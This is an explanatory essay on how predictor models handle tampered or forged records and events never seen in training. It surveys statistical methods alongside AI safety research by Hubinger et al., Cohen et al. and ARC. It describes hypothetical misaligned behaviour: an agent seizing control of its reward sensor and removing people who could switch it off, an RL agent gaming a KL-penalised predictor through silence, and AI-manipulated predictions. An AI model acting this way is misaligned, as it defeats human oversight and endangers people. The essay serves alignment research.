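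Suppose the predictor gives such an AI a prior of 1%, and each of two breakthroughs would otherwise have a 1% chance. Requesting both in one prompt gives only about a 1% chance of an honest answer. With two separate prompts, each answer has about a 50% chance of being honest, so the chance that both are honest is about 25%. When the results are more likely, a single prompt can be better, because every extra prompt adds another risk of manipulation. If the breakthroughs have chances of 90% and 10% and the prior is 10%, the chance of getting both honestly is about 45% with one prompt and about 42% with two.

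These figures treat manipulation in the two prompts as independent, but according to the post, it may not be independent from the user's point of view. Separate prompts also lose their advantage if the user pastes the first answer into the second prompt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year of research appearing overnight is less probable than the same research appearing after a year.

A commenter on the post questioned the assumption that the AI could match any condition. If a user chose at random from ten equally useful conditions, the AI would guess correctly at most one time in ten. The discussion that followed suggests that the random choice helps less than it seems to. Suppose there are four conditions, each with a probability of 1/8, and only one can come true. Picking one at random doubles the odds of manipulation, because an AI that guesses would match it with a probability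 of 1/4, twice its 1/8 probability otherwise. But asking for any one of the four also doubles the odds, because the probability that one of them comes true is 1/2. In this example the benefit comes from asking for something less specific, which doesn't require a random choice. The commenters had not proved that this always holds.

### The reply that the world may be less strange

A real success that is improbable in the world as we know it can be much less improbable in a slightly different one. Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who asks a predictor for remarkably good AI safety research, dated today. They say the predictor might describe a world in which the field is further along than we thought, rather than one with a hostile AI. In their view, this could limit how improbable the request is, and so how strange the predicted world becomes.

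In the formula, this reply concerns P(S), which is a sum over possible worlds w:

P(S) = Σ_w P(w) · P(S | w).

The figure of 1 in 10 million for the billion-dollar profit might apply only to a familiar economy. Suppose the predictor also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a boom in which 1% of young companies make that much. The boom adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to P(S). This raises the break-even prior from 9 in a million to about 9 in 10,000. A prior of 1 in 10,000 for tampering now gives a posterior of about 10% instead of 92%.

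Other worlds can also raise P(T). In one of them, new technology might make bank statements easy to forge, and a predictor that gives probability to booms should give some to this as well. The reply therefore reduces the probability of tampering only if the other worlds help real success more than they help forgery.

It also depends on the predictor treating such worlds as plausible. A predictor trained on thousands of reports about the present economy has strong evidence that there is no boom, and a prompt that includes today's ordinary business news would add to that evidence. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could remove whatever contradicts the condition from the training data. They warn that this fails if the predictor learns to predict the filtering itself, because it could then attribute the missing news to filtering rather than to a boom.

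## What statistics and Bayesian theory say about kinds of event never seen

The odds formula needs a prior for the new method of forgery, and nobody can get one by counting past cases, because there are none. Statisticians can still estimate or put bounds on the probability of something that has never happened. Bayesian theory instead compares whole models of the world. Both approaches describe an ideal reasoner who makes the best use of the data and some stated assumptions, and a trained network may fall well short of that ideal.

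### No forgeries in n statements

Suppose inspectors examine n bank statements and find that s of them are forgeries. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from his eighteenth-century work on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, puts the probability that the next statement is a forgery at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If none of 998 statements is forged, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the next one will be. The rule assumes that the statements are independent, that one fixed rate of forgery applies to all of them, and that every possible rate was equally plausible at the start. The last assumption has the same effect as adding one imaginary forgery and one imaginary honest statement to the count. The probability is above zero only because the rule assumes that forgery is possible.

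The answer also depends on how finely the inspectors divide up forgery. With k categories, the rule gives category i a probability of (sᵢ + 1)/(n + k). Suppose the inspectors have seen 998 statements, all honest. If the categories are "honest" and "forged", forgery gets 1 in 1,000. If the inspectors instead list 1,000 methods of forgery, k is 1,001, and with the same statements each method gets 1 in 1,999, or about 50% for all the methods together.

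The "rule of three" assumes nothing in advance about which forgery rates are plausible, but it gives only an upper limit on the rate. If the rate is p, the chance of n honest statements in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so n statements without a forgery rule out any rate above 3/n at 95% confidence. The 0.3% limit in the audit test comes from this rule, with n = 1,000. With the numbers used for the billion-dollar statement, tampering became as probable as real success at a prior of 9 in a million. The limit falls below that only after about 330,000 honest statements. The true rate could also be zero, so the rule can't show that a predictor should give forgery any probability.

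Both rules count only the forgeries that inspectors recognize. If inspectors recognize a fraction d of forgeries, the limit on the true rate is 3/(n · d). A million statements that all look honest give a limit of 3 in 10,000 if inspectors recognize one forgery in a hundred, and no limit if they recognize none.

The assumption of a fixed rate is just as doubtful. Forgers choose when to forge, so the rate may be quite different for modest statements than for spectacular ones. If no statement in the data showed a profit of a billion dollars, then n is zero for statements that do. Laplace's rule then gives 1/2, and the rule of three gives no upper limit.

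### Counting the methods seen once

A history of surprises is evidence that there will be more of them. I. J. Good made this precise in 1953, with an idea he credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen, is

N₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

If 40 methods appear only once in a file of 1,000 exposed forgeries, the estimate is that 4% of future forgeries will use a method that isn't in the file. This is because, if you remove each forgery in turn and compare its method with those of the other 999, exactly 40 have no match. So 4% of the forgeries used a method that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

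*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the estimate's accuracy. With probability at least 1 − γ, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states, the missing mass differs from the estimate by no more than

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n).

At 95% confidence, this bound is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 forgeries and half a percentage point for a million. The bound holds whatever the true probabilities are, so the actual error is often smaller. But the bound is far too loose to show that the missing mass is only a few in a million.

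The estimate can still supply a usable prior for forgery methods that don't appear in the file. If one statement in 10,000 is a forgery and 4% of forgeries use a new method, the prior for a forgery by a new method is 4 in a million. With the earlier figures for how often a forger and a real profit would produce the billion-dollar statement, that prior becomes a posterior of about 31%.

However, the 4% covers all unseen methods together, and the counts can't be used to divide it among them. They don't distinguish a method that needs a cheap screen from one that needs tiny machines, because both have a count of zero. The total may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the profit is real, but someone deciding which sensor to protect needs a probability for each method and has to get it from knowledge of screens and machines.

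The estimate also fails for this kind of dataset. If every record is honest and the categories are methods of forgery, no method appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Even the file of exposed forgeries is biased, because the methods most likely to be missing are the ones investigators don't know how to detect.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

The Good-Turing argument does apply to language models in one respect. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use it to explain why these models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. If a statement of this kind isn't in the training data, there is no rule for working out whether it is true.

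The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. The documents are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, each contains at most one such statement, and every statement in the training data is true. The model is also calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability each appear, on average, in that share of real documents.

If half the statements in the training data appear exactly once, then about half of new documents will contain a fact the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for unseen statements. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. For any training method, they show that with probability at least 99% over the choice of training data,

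hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the share of facts seen exactly once, F is the number of true facts of this type, and H is the number of possible false ones. With a million documents, a perfectly calibrated model, M at 50% and a million falsehoods for every fact, the rate is at least 49%.

So even when a dataset contains no errors, its best predictor still gives a lot of probability to things the dataset doesn't contain. This counts against the simplest version of the view that a model can only expect what it has seen. But the bound needs a regularity assumption, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true and that none of them has a very large probability. *Innovation* (2026) describes a weaker version, in which an unseen statement's probability of being true may be up to r times the average. Both versions fit statements about lunches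 better than methods of forgery, because some methods are far easier than others.

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which a model can work out by learning a rule, as it can when comparing two numbers. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts. Tampering involves both types. Whether a screen can fool a camera follows from optics, while whether a thief used one last night is arbitrary. A Good-Turing argument can justify reserving some probability for unseen arbitrary events, but a predictor needs a model of cameras to work out whether a screen can fool one.

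### Programs that fit the same records

A Bayesian reasoner can compare models of how records come about. Ray Solomonoff worked out the most general form of this in the 1960s. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that output probabilities for the next record. A program that is L bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. By the odds formula, the ratio of the weights of two programs A and B after some data is

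w(A | data) / w(B | data) = 2^(L_B − L_A) · A(data) / B(data),

where A(data) is the probability that A gave to the records that actually occurred.

Let B be a trusting model, in which a record always matches the world, and let A be a sensor model, in which the record comes from a device or author that someone can interfere with. If every record so far was honest and both models forecast those records equally well, the last factor is 1. Suppose the sensor model needs 20 more bits. It then starts out 2²⁰ (about a million) times less probable than the trusting model, and that ratio is the same after a trillion honest records.

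The prior for tampering is lower than the prior for the sensor model if tampering isn't certain under that model. If the sensor model has a prior of about 1 in a million and gives a 1% chance that someone forged a particular statement, the overall prior for that forgery is about 1 in 100 million. If the sensor model were the shorter program, it would get most of the weight, and the prior for the forgery would be close to 1%.

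Either program could be shorter. A program that assumes the picture matches the vault has to identify the diamond among everything else in the building and link the picture to it. A program that models the sensor can calculate what light reaches the lens, which may take very little extra code if the program already contains the physics of light. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which need not favor the shorter program.

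#### When the ratio does change

Some sensor models forecast honest records less well than a trusting model does. A sensor model that gives each record a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a visible forgery assigns slightly less probability to every honest record, and after a million of them its weight has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. If a sensor model starts with every rate of forgery equally plausible, as Laplace's rule does, its weight falls by a factor of about a million over the same records.

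Honest training data count heavily against the hypothesis that tampering is common everywhere, but not against the hypothesis that it happens in situations the data never covered. For example, if no training record comes from a situation where people have a strong motive and the means to tamper, the data don't count against a sensor model in which people tamper only in such situations.

#### Honest until now

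The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, "records are honest until tonight and forged from tomorrow" fits every honest record in the data.

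A prior based on program length gives the grue-like hypothesis less weight, because its program has to include the date. Picking out one day from a million takes about 20 bits, so a switch to forgery tomorrow gets less than a millionth of the weight of "always honest". But the switch could depend on a reason instead of a date. If the program already models money and motives, "honest unless forgery pays well enough" may be a short addition, and it predicts forgery in cases like the billion-dollar statement.

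But simplicity alone does not favor this hypothesis over its opposite, "honest unless profits are modest", which is about as short. If the data contain honest statements of modest profits, they refute the opposite, but not "when profits are enormous, auditors confirm them whether or not they are true". To choose between the remaining hypotheses, the reasoner has to know something about forgers and auditors.

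Goodman also noticed that simplicity depends on the language. For someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", "green" needs a date in its definition. He proposed preferring terms that people have often used in successful predictions. Program length has a similar weakness, since a programming language with a built-in command for "unless someone interfered" would make sensor models shorter. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, and evidence from the data normally outweighs that difference. But the data can't favor either of two models that forecast them equally well, so the 20 bits may partly reflect the choice of language.

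### Two models of where reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, bases an argument about AI risk on a pair of models like these. The argument concerns reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. In the paper's thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number, software reads it, and the agent receives it as its reward.

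Cohen explains in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that two models fit the agent's past rewards equally well. On the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. On the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. These correspond to a trusting model and a sensor model. The paper's conclusion rests on six assumptions:

- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
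- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally on that basis.
- It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
- It can test the two models against each other cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

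Under the first four assumptions, the agent would run an experiment, such as putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would match the number the camera sees, which would refute the distal model. The agent could then get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and removing every threat to that control, including people who might switch the agent off. In Cohen's summary, such an agent, planning over the long term, would cause everyone to die.

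The third assumption matters most for predictors, and Cohen thinks it fails for some systems. An agent that has only played chess would find "I am rewarded for winning" far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that stores the result. For an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers, the proximal model adds little complexity. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he adds that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses and so be less competent. He bases this on what competence usually requires and doesn't measure the bias of any actual system.

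Cohen also considers whether developers could teach the agent the difference. They might hold up the piece of paper themselves and press a button to signal that the resulting reward doesn't count. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits every observation. The change might make the proximal model longer without lengthening the distal one, and he suggests that researchers look into whether this could lead the agent to favor the distal model.

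The main objection to the argument is that an agent trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward. Training may instead produce an agent that wants to win at chess or help people and never considers where its reward comes from. Cohen replies by describing an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form and test hypotheses about what earns reward in each game, and he argues that it would then use the same strategy elsewhere. His opponents answer that human players rely on prior ideas about what counts as success. An agent might also form the proximal hypothesis and choose not to act on it, just as a person can believe a drug would be intensely pleasant and still refuse it. The video game example makes it plausible that capable agents consider hypotheses about reward, but it is weaker evidence that they would pursue reward regardless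 of the consequences.

This objection doesn't apply to a predictor, which only has to forecast records and doesn't need to want reward. But a predictor also can't put a piece of paper in front of the lens to test its trusting model against its sensor model. To tell them apart, it would need training records of somebody else doing so, and when tampering is novel there are none. The odds between the two models therefore stay at their prior value.

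### A floor under simple alternatives

Cohen later worked with Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on what a Bayesian predictor does in unprecedented situations. Developers often start with a model that predicts human text, then train it further to get high rewards, with a penalty (the KL divergence) for behavior to which the original model gives low probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that this penalty is weak protection if the original model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, even if the people it learned from would never misbehave.

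The proof takes any program in the predictor's set and builds a second one. The second makes the same forecasts as the first until some event E that has never happened before. After E, it forecasts that the person will switch to a strategy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. This requires extra code, of length

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward measure, v is the target level of reward, ξ is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. Until E happens, the two programs make identical forecasts, so no earlier data can distinguish them. When E happens, the second program still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. An agent can exploit that weight to get a high reward, at a penalty that depends on Δ.

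The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data can only make E more complicated, since the simple events have mostly happened already. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest in the second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In practice, some fairly simple events will never have happened even in an enormous dataset.

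The same construction applies to forgery. Let E be the first time a young company reports a profit of a billion dollars, and let the second program forecast that the auditor finds a forgery. If that forecast takes 20 extra bits, forgery has a prior of at least about one in a million, whatever the honest training data contained. With the earlier numbers, the billion-dollar statement raises the probability of forgery to about 10%. With 17 extra bits, it would be about 46%.

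But this floor applies to any continuation that takes equally little code to describe, including nonsense. An auditor's report that consists of the letter A repeated forever has a shorter description than almost any forgery, so the theorem guarantees it a small probability too. The proof doesn't depend on evidence about human motives. With such evidence, a reasoner could give forgery a probability much higher than the floor.

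#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward the more cheerful the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats. Ten nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000.

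With the larger allowance, the agent learned to make the teacher say nothing, so that the student said nothing back. It used much of its allowance early, after which Mixtral gave continued silence a fairly high probability. With the smaller allowance, the agent did this only some of the time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gave this simple behavior more probability than its training data justified.

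That is some evidence that real predictors keep probability on simple patterns they haven't seen. It is weaker evidence about forgery, because silence is about as simple as behavior can be. Cohen and colleagues also say that ordinary samples from the predictor are fairly unlikely to show such behavior, and that the agent found it by searching for reward. They do not claim the experiment confirms the theorem, since both Mixtral and the training were too weak for that.

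#### A predictor that declines to answer

They propose a more pessimistic predictor as a remedy. It keeps a set of leading models and gives each outcome the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probability left over is the chance that it requests help from a person. Suppose a trusting model gives a clean audit 100%, and a sensor model gives it 40% and a report of forgery 60%. The pessimistic predictor would give the clean audit 40% and the report of forgery zero, and would request help with probability 60%.

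This would show that the two models disagree, but not which one is right. It works only if the set of leading models includes the sensor model. If the sensor model is a million times less probable than the trusting one, the set has to include models with weights that low. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to approximate this kind of predictor in practice.

### Explanations nobody has listed

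Solomonoff induction considers every computable model, so it includes every hypothesis about forgery that a program can express. Nobody can run it, because it requires evaluating infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Any real reasoner works with a smaller set of hypotheses and gives no probability to those outside it. Leaving a hypothesis out has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, even though the reasoner never judged it to be impossible.

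The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed a partial remedy in *Scientific Inference* (1970), which is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. A reasoner who later thinks of a new explanation can give it some of the catch-all's probability. But conditioning on a record also requires the probability of that record under the catch-all, and "something I haven't thought of" is too vague to determine one.

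In the billion-dollar statement example, tampering by the new method had a prior of one in a million and a posterior of 10%, and real success had a posterior of 90%. A catch-all added with a prior of 1 in 1,000 would have a posterior of about 1% if the statement had a probability of one in a million under it, and 50% if that probability were 1 in 10,000. The odds between tampering and real success stay at 1 to 9 in both cases, but a reasoner can't state how probable either is without knowing the statement's probability under the catch-all.

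A reasoner with a long history of surprising records could estimate the catch-all's probability. If 200 young companies had reported spectacular profits, and ten of those cases turned out to have an explanation nobody had thought of, the catch-all should get roughly 5% for the next such report. As with the Good-Turing estimate, the reasoner needs past surprises to count, and a dataset of honest records has none.

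*"Reverse Bayesianism"*, by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), gives a rule for how probabilities should change when someone thinks of a new possibility. The probabilities of the old possibilities should all shrink by the same proportion, so that their ratios stay the same. Suppose an investigator gives a 90% probability to an honest statement, 8% to an altered ledger and 2% to stolen letterhead. She then learns that a screen can fool the scanner that copies the bank's records, and gives this trick 5%. The other probabilities become 85.5%, 7.6% and 1.9%.

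The rule divides the remaining 95% among the older possibilities but doesn't set the 5%. Its ratios can also be wrong when the discovery is evidence about the older possibilities. If the investigator learned of the screen because the police had arrested a gang that also stole letterhead, she should raise the probability of stolen letterhead relative to an altered ledger.

In a later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø allow for people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe, and who can give that discovery a probability. A predictor looking at bank statements could likewise give 1% to "a method of forgery I can't describe". To forecast the auditor's report, it would still have to judge how likely an auditor is to notice such a forgery.

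## The case that honest training records teach a predictor to ignore tampering

An ideal Bayesian reasoner doesn't discard a model that allows for tampering just because a model that trusts the sensors forecasts the data equally well, so a surprising enough record can still raise the probability it gives to tampering. But training a network produces a single set of weights, which might implement only the trusting model. In that case, no record could make the predictor give any probability to tampering.

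The argument that training will do this has four premises:

1. Every training record is honest.
2. The trusting model and the sensor model therefore forecast the training records equally well, so they have the same training loss (the average penalty).
3. When two models have the same loss, training settles on the cheaper one.
4. The trusting model is cheaper, because it needs no account of cameras, authors or anyone who might interfere with them.

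If all four are true, the network treats the billion-dollar bank statement as accurate, and would do the same with a trillion-dollar one. How plausible the four are depends heavily on what the training data contain.

### Honest data and equal losses

Internet text includes retractions, hoaxes, reports of fraud and notices that a weather station's thermometer was faulty, so it isn't honest in the required sense. A trusting model doesn't account well for a journal withdrawing a result, so it gives retraction notices very little probability.

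Even if such documents are rare, the difference adds up. Suppose one document in 100,000 is a retraction, and a trusting model gives each retraction a probability of one in a billion while a sensor model gives it one in a thousand. The sensor model's penalty is then lower by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, on each retraction. A billion documents would include 10,000 retractions, so its total penalty would be lower by about 138,000, or about 200,000 bits. That is far more than the 20 extra bits the sensor model needed in the earlier example.

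An ideal reasoner would adopt the sensor model long before the end of that dataset. Training pushes a real network toward it less strongly, because the sensor model lowers the loss by an average of only 0.00014 per document. If the network's capacity is limited, it may lower its loss more by improving its grammar.

Dishonest records also may not teach a predictor about new kinds of tampering. The predictor could keep a model that treats records as accurate and add a list of exceptions, such as "thermometers sometimes stick". Suppose each exception takes 50 bits, and a general account of how sensors and authors go wrong takes 2,000. The list is shorter until the data contain 40 kinds of failure. A million records from stuck thermometers count as only one kind, so the variety of failures matters more than their number.

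The kinds of failure in the training data matter too. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that sensor readings are normally consistent because they reflect one coherent world, but after tampering they are consistent because somebody designed them to be. Sensors that break by accident tend to go dark, stick or drift, and rarely show a convincing diamond. A predictor that learned about failure only from broken sensors might learn that false readings look wrong, which would make it easier to fool. Hoaxes and frauds are more instructive because people make them to be convincing.

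The argument is therefore weak for a model trained on a large part of the internet. It is more likely to hold for one trained on a narrow dataset, such as ten years of footage from one camera in a quiet room. But even there, the trusting model can't ignore the camera completely. When a cleaner walks past the lens, the diamond disappears from the picture but stays on the pedestal. When a lamp fails, the picture goes dark. These records are honest, and forecasting them requires some account of what the camera can see. A screen is another object in front of the lens, though the predictor has never seen an object there that displayed a picture of a diamond.

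### Objects or physics

Whether the trusting model is simpler depends on what the predictor is built from. In its post on anomaly detection, ARC contrasts two predictors that both forecast that a diamond will stay on camera. A very simple one might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic and assume that their properties are stable. A more complex one might have a detailed model of physics, in which the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and the picture results from photons bouncing off it.

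If a robber replaces the diamond with a replica between two frames, nothing would lead the object-based predictor to model a swap, because the picture hasn't changed and the predictor assumes that objects persist. To model one, it would need additional concepts, such as "replica" and "replace". The physics-based predictor can already represent the replica, which is another arrangement of atoms. It can also represent a screen, which emits photons like anything else that glows.

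The physics-based predictor can represent a screen in front of the camera and still give it too little probability, because atoms almost never form one by chance. It will give the screen a reasonable probability only if its model also includes people who want diamonds and know how to build things.

The object-based predictor probably has the shorter description for footage of one room with three objects in it. But each new kind of object lengthens that description, while the laws of physics stay the same. With varied enough data, the physics-based predictor could have the shorter description, although simulating atoms would take far more computation than any network can do. Real predictors presumably use rough physics for some things and ready-made objects for others.

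#### A cheap test for prime numbers

ARC gives a mathematical example of how the argument could succeed. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by computing aⁿ for some smaller number a and dividing the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime.

The exceptions include the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561.

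A learner that sees random large numbers and how they behave under the Fermat test might form the concept "prime" to explain why some of them pass, and use the test as its definition. Carmichael numbers are so rare that this would almost never cause an error. Better tests are more complicated, and mathematicians didn't have them until the 1970s. But if someone asks the learner for a large prime with a property that is rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers, it may well supply a Carmichael number. Similarly, asking a predictor about an extremely good result could select the cases in which a simple concept of success fails.

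The example also suggests an outcome that the four premises leave out. A predictor might correctly forecast smiling faces on camera both when people are happy and when somebody has tampered with the camera, using a calculation that doesn't distinguish the two cases. ARC says that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" which is true. It wouldn't be a trusting model, because it forecasts the tampered footage correctly, but it wouldn't assign tampering its own probability either.

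ARC has no clear example of a calculation with two distinct causes that no known efficient method can tell apart. Even for prime numbers, better tests can tell the two causes apart. The author would still give only about a 20% chance that efficient methods can always distinguish such causes, in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. That estimate is a guess about a claim nobody has yet made precise.

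#### Which kind of cheapness training prefers

The premise that training picks the simpler model is hard to assess without a definition of "simpler", which could mean a shorter description, less computation or fewer training steps to find. A network may also learn a passable trusting model early on, leaving errors too small for training to move it to a different one. Or it may have learned about cameras for some unrelated task and can easily reuse that knowledge.

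Hubinger and colleagues consider the related question of whether a predictor will treat an unlikely prompt as a real record, as its users intend, or as something a person typed. They say this mostly depends on the network's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some patterns over others that fit the training data equally well. They are quite uncertain which behavior these biases favor, but they find the intended one at least plausible.

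### Two toy worlds

ARC proposes small artificial worlds for studying these questions. One is a grid with walls, rocks of various weights and colors, and a diamond on a pressure plate. The plate measures the weight of whatever is on it, and two cameras record the color of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push things around for 200 time steps. Then a robber becomes active and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid.

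A model receives the starting layout and the robot's actions, and learns to forecast the camera and plate readings. The readings may look right because the robot trapped the robber and the diamond never moved, or because diamond-colored objects ended up in front of the cameras and something as heavy as the diamond later landed on the plate. The task is to tell these cases apart, so that people can choose plans that protect the diamond.

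The other world uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In ARC's version, the grid is 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). An agent can insert gliders at the edge.

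A glider takes 200 steps to travel from one sensor to the other. In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single glider has made that trip. In the test cases, two gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart, so the readings look as if they came from a single glider.

In the Game of Life, a predictor can be simple to describe but take a lot of computation to run. The rule for the cells is very short, and a predictor that applied it would handle the two-glider case even if its training data never included one. But following the whole grid for 200 steps takes two million cell updates, while assuming that one glider caused both signals takes almost no computation.

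ARC expects that a classifier trained to distinguish the cases will work in these worlds, because it sees little reason for the classifier to instead learn what a person watching the sensors would think. It thinks the task is much harder for methods that look only for an unusual explanation inside the model. It also says the model will probably need additional training targets, such as the full state of the grid, to learn how the world works. Those targets would break the tie between the trusting model and the sensor model, because predicting the whole grid requires tracking every glider.

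To test the four-premise argument, a researcher would have to leave those targets out and ask the model to reason backwards from sensor readings. She could add a third sensor at (50, 50) and train the model on honest cases only. She would then give it readings from the outer two sensors, without saying where gliders entered, and ask for the middle sensor's reading at step 100. A single glider makes that cell alive, while two separate gliders usually leave it dead. The model's forecast would indicate how much probability it gives to an imitation absent from its training data. The vault programs of Roger and colleagues involve a similar scenario, but their untrusted training set contains tampering, so a predictor trained on it would have examples of it to learn from.

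### Making the trusting model win

Some researchers would like a predictor to ignore tampering, at least for certain uses. In the vault, for example, they might want it to always forecast what a working camera would show. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and put up a screen, the predictor then forecasts an empty pedestal, and the plan gets a low rating. The same behavior is dangerous when people use the predictor to work out what happened from real footage, because it would mistake the picture on the screen for the diamond.

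John Maxwell, one of the people whose proposals ARC answered in its list of counterexamples, suggested training this habit into a predictor with doctored data. One of his datasets is for sensors that don't exist. The developers film a room with a rotating camera, then mount a microphone on the wall and film the room again. The predictor is given the first film, which shows no microphone, and must forecast what the microphone recorded during the second. The best forecast is that the microphone works normally even though it isn't there.

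Another dataset concerns tampering:

1. The developers put a microphone in the corner of the vault and switch it on.
2. A robotic arm moves next to it.
3. The arm tampers with the microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps.
4. The developers replace it with a new microphone of the same type.
5. Somebody walks underneath the new microphone, in full view of a camera.
6. The developers splice the audio together. They use the old microphone's recording for the first two steps, a signal that says "TAMPERING ACTIVE" for the third, nothing for the fourth, and the new microphone's recording for the fifth.
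7. The predictor has to forecast the spliced audio from the arm's movements and the camera footage, with the replacement cut out.

A sensor model forecasts silence in the last part of the audio because the arm has disabled the microphone. The target contains footsteps, so the sensor model gets a much larger penalty than a model that forecasts the audio as if the microphone still worked. The difference in penalty separates the two models, which honest data alone can't do.

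Paul Christiano replied that the predictor might learn to forecast whatever process produced the data. Such a predictor would be a third model, one that represents the developers swapping microphones and splicing audio. It forecasts the doctored records as well as the trusting model does. The two models' forecasts differ when the tampering is new. If the developers don't recognize a screen in front of a camera, they won't splice in footage of an empty pedestal. The third model would therefore forecast a picture of a diamond, as an ordinary predictor would.

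Maxwell had anticipated models that refer to doctoring. He suggested training a classifier to spot doctored records and improving the doctoring until the classifier fails, or altering the live data to look doctored too. He also suggested removing the idea of doctoring from what the predictor knows, though Christiano doubted that developers could remove knowledge of whole kinds of sensors from an intelligent model without harming its performance.

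Better fakes don't fully answer Christiano's objection. If nobody can distinguish doctored records from ordinary ones, the predictor has more reason to give probability to any record being doctored. The spliced audio is itself fabricated, because it contains footsteps the original microphone never picked up. The method uses examples of tampering to teach a predictor to ignore tampering, but a capable predictor might instead learn from them that records can be tampered with.

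### Genuine labels and filtered data

Hubinger and colleagues propose keeping part of the data strictly honest. Developers would label every training text with its date and web address, so that users could ask for a document from a particular site on a particular day. The predictor might give some probability to a label being wrong, so the developers would commit in advance to making every training label as genuine as they can, and make this commitment as obvious to the predictor as possible.

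This is meant to make the training labels honest, as the argument assumes. Users could still put false labels in their prompts, such as a date in the future. If the predictor has learned to forecast only its training data, where such labels are always right, it should treat the false label as right. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it might instead have learned to forecast any similar-looking stream of data, including prompts. False labels in prompts would then matter.

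Hubinger and colleagues describe evidence, which they call preliminary and indirect, that a language model can doubt a document because of its date. They asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it accepted with earlier dates. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of midterm election results in a year without midterms, and one about snow in New York in July. These results suggest that the model had some idea that documents can be inauthentic, but no reliable understanding of how inauthentic ones come about.

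Genuine labels could give a predictor reason to treat even an unlikely document as real. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a prompt contains a paper announcing a cure, labeled with the address of a respected journal. The journal has a one in a million chance of publishing such a paper this week. A wrongly labeled text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a parody of this kind. If one label in 100 is wrong, the real paper and the parody are equally probable. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the real paper is 100 times more probable than the parody.

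However, a genuine label only rules out errors about where and when the text appeared, so forgers can still work at an earlier stage of the observation process. If a scientist invents data and gets them into the journal, the fabricated record has a genuine web address.

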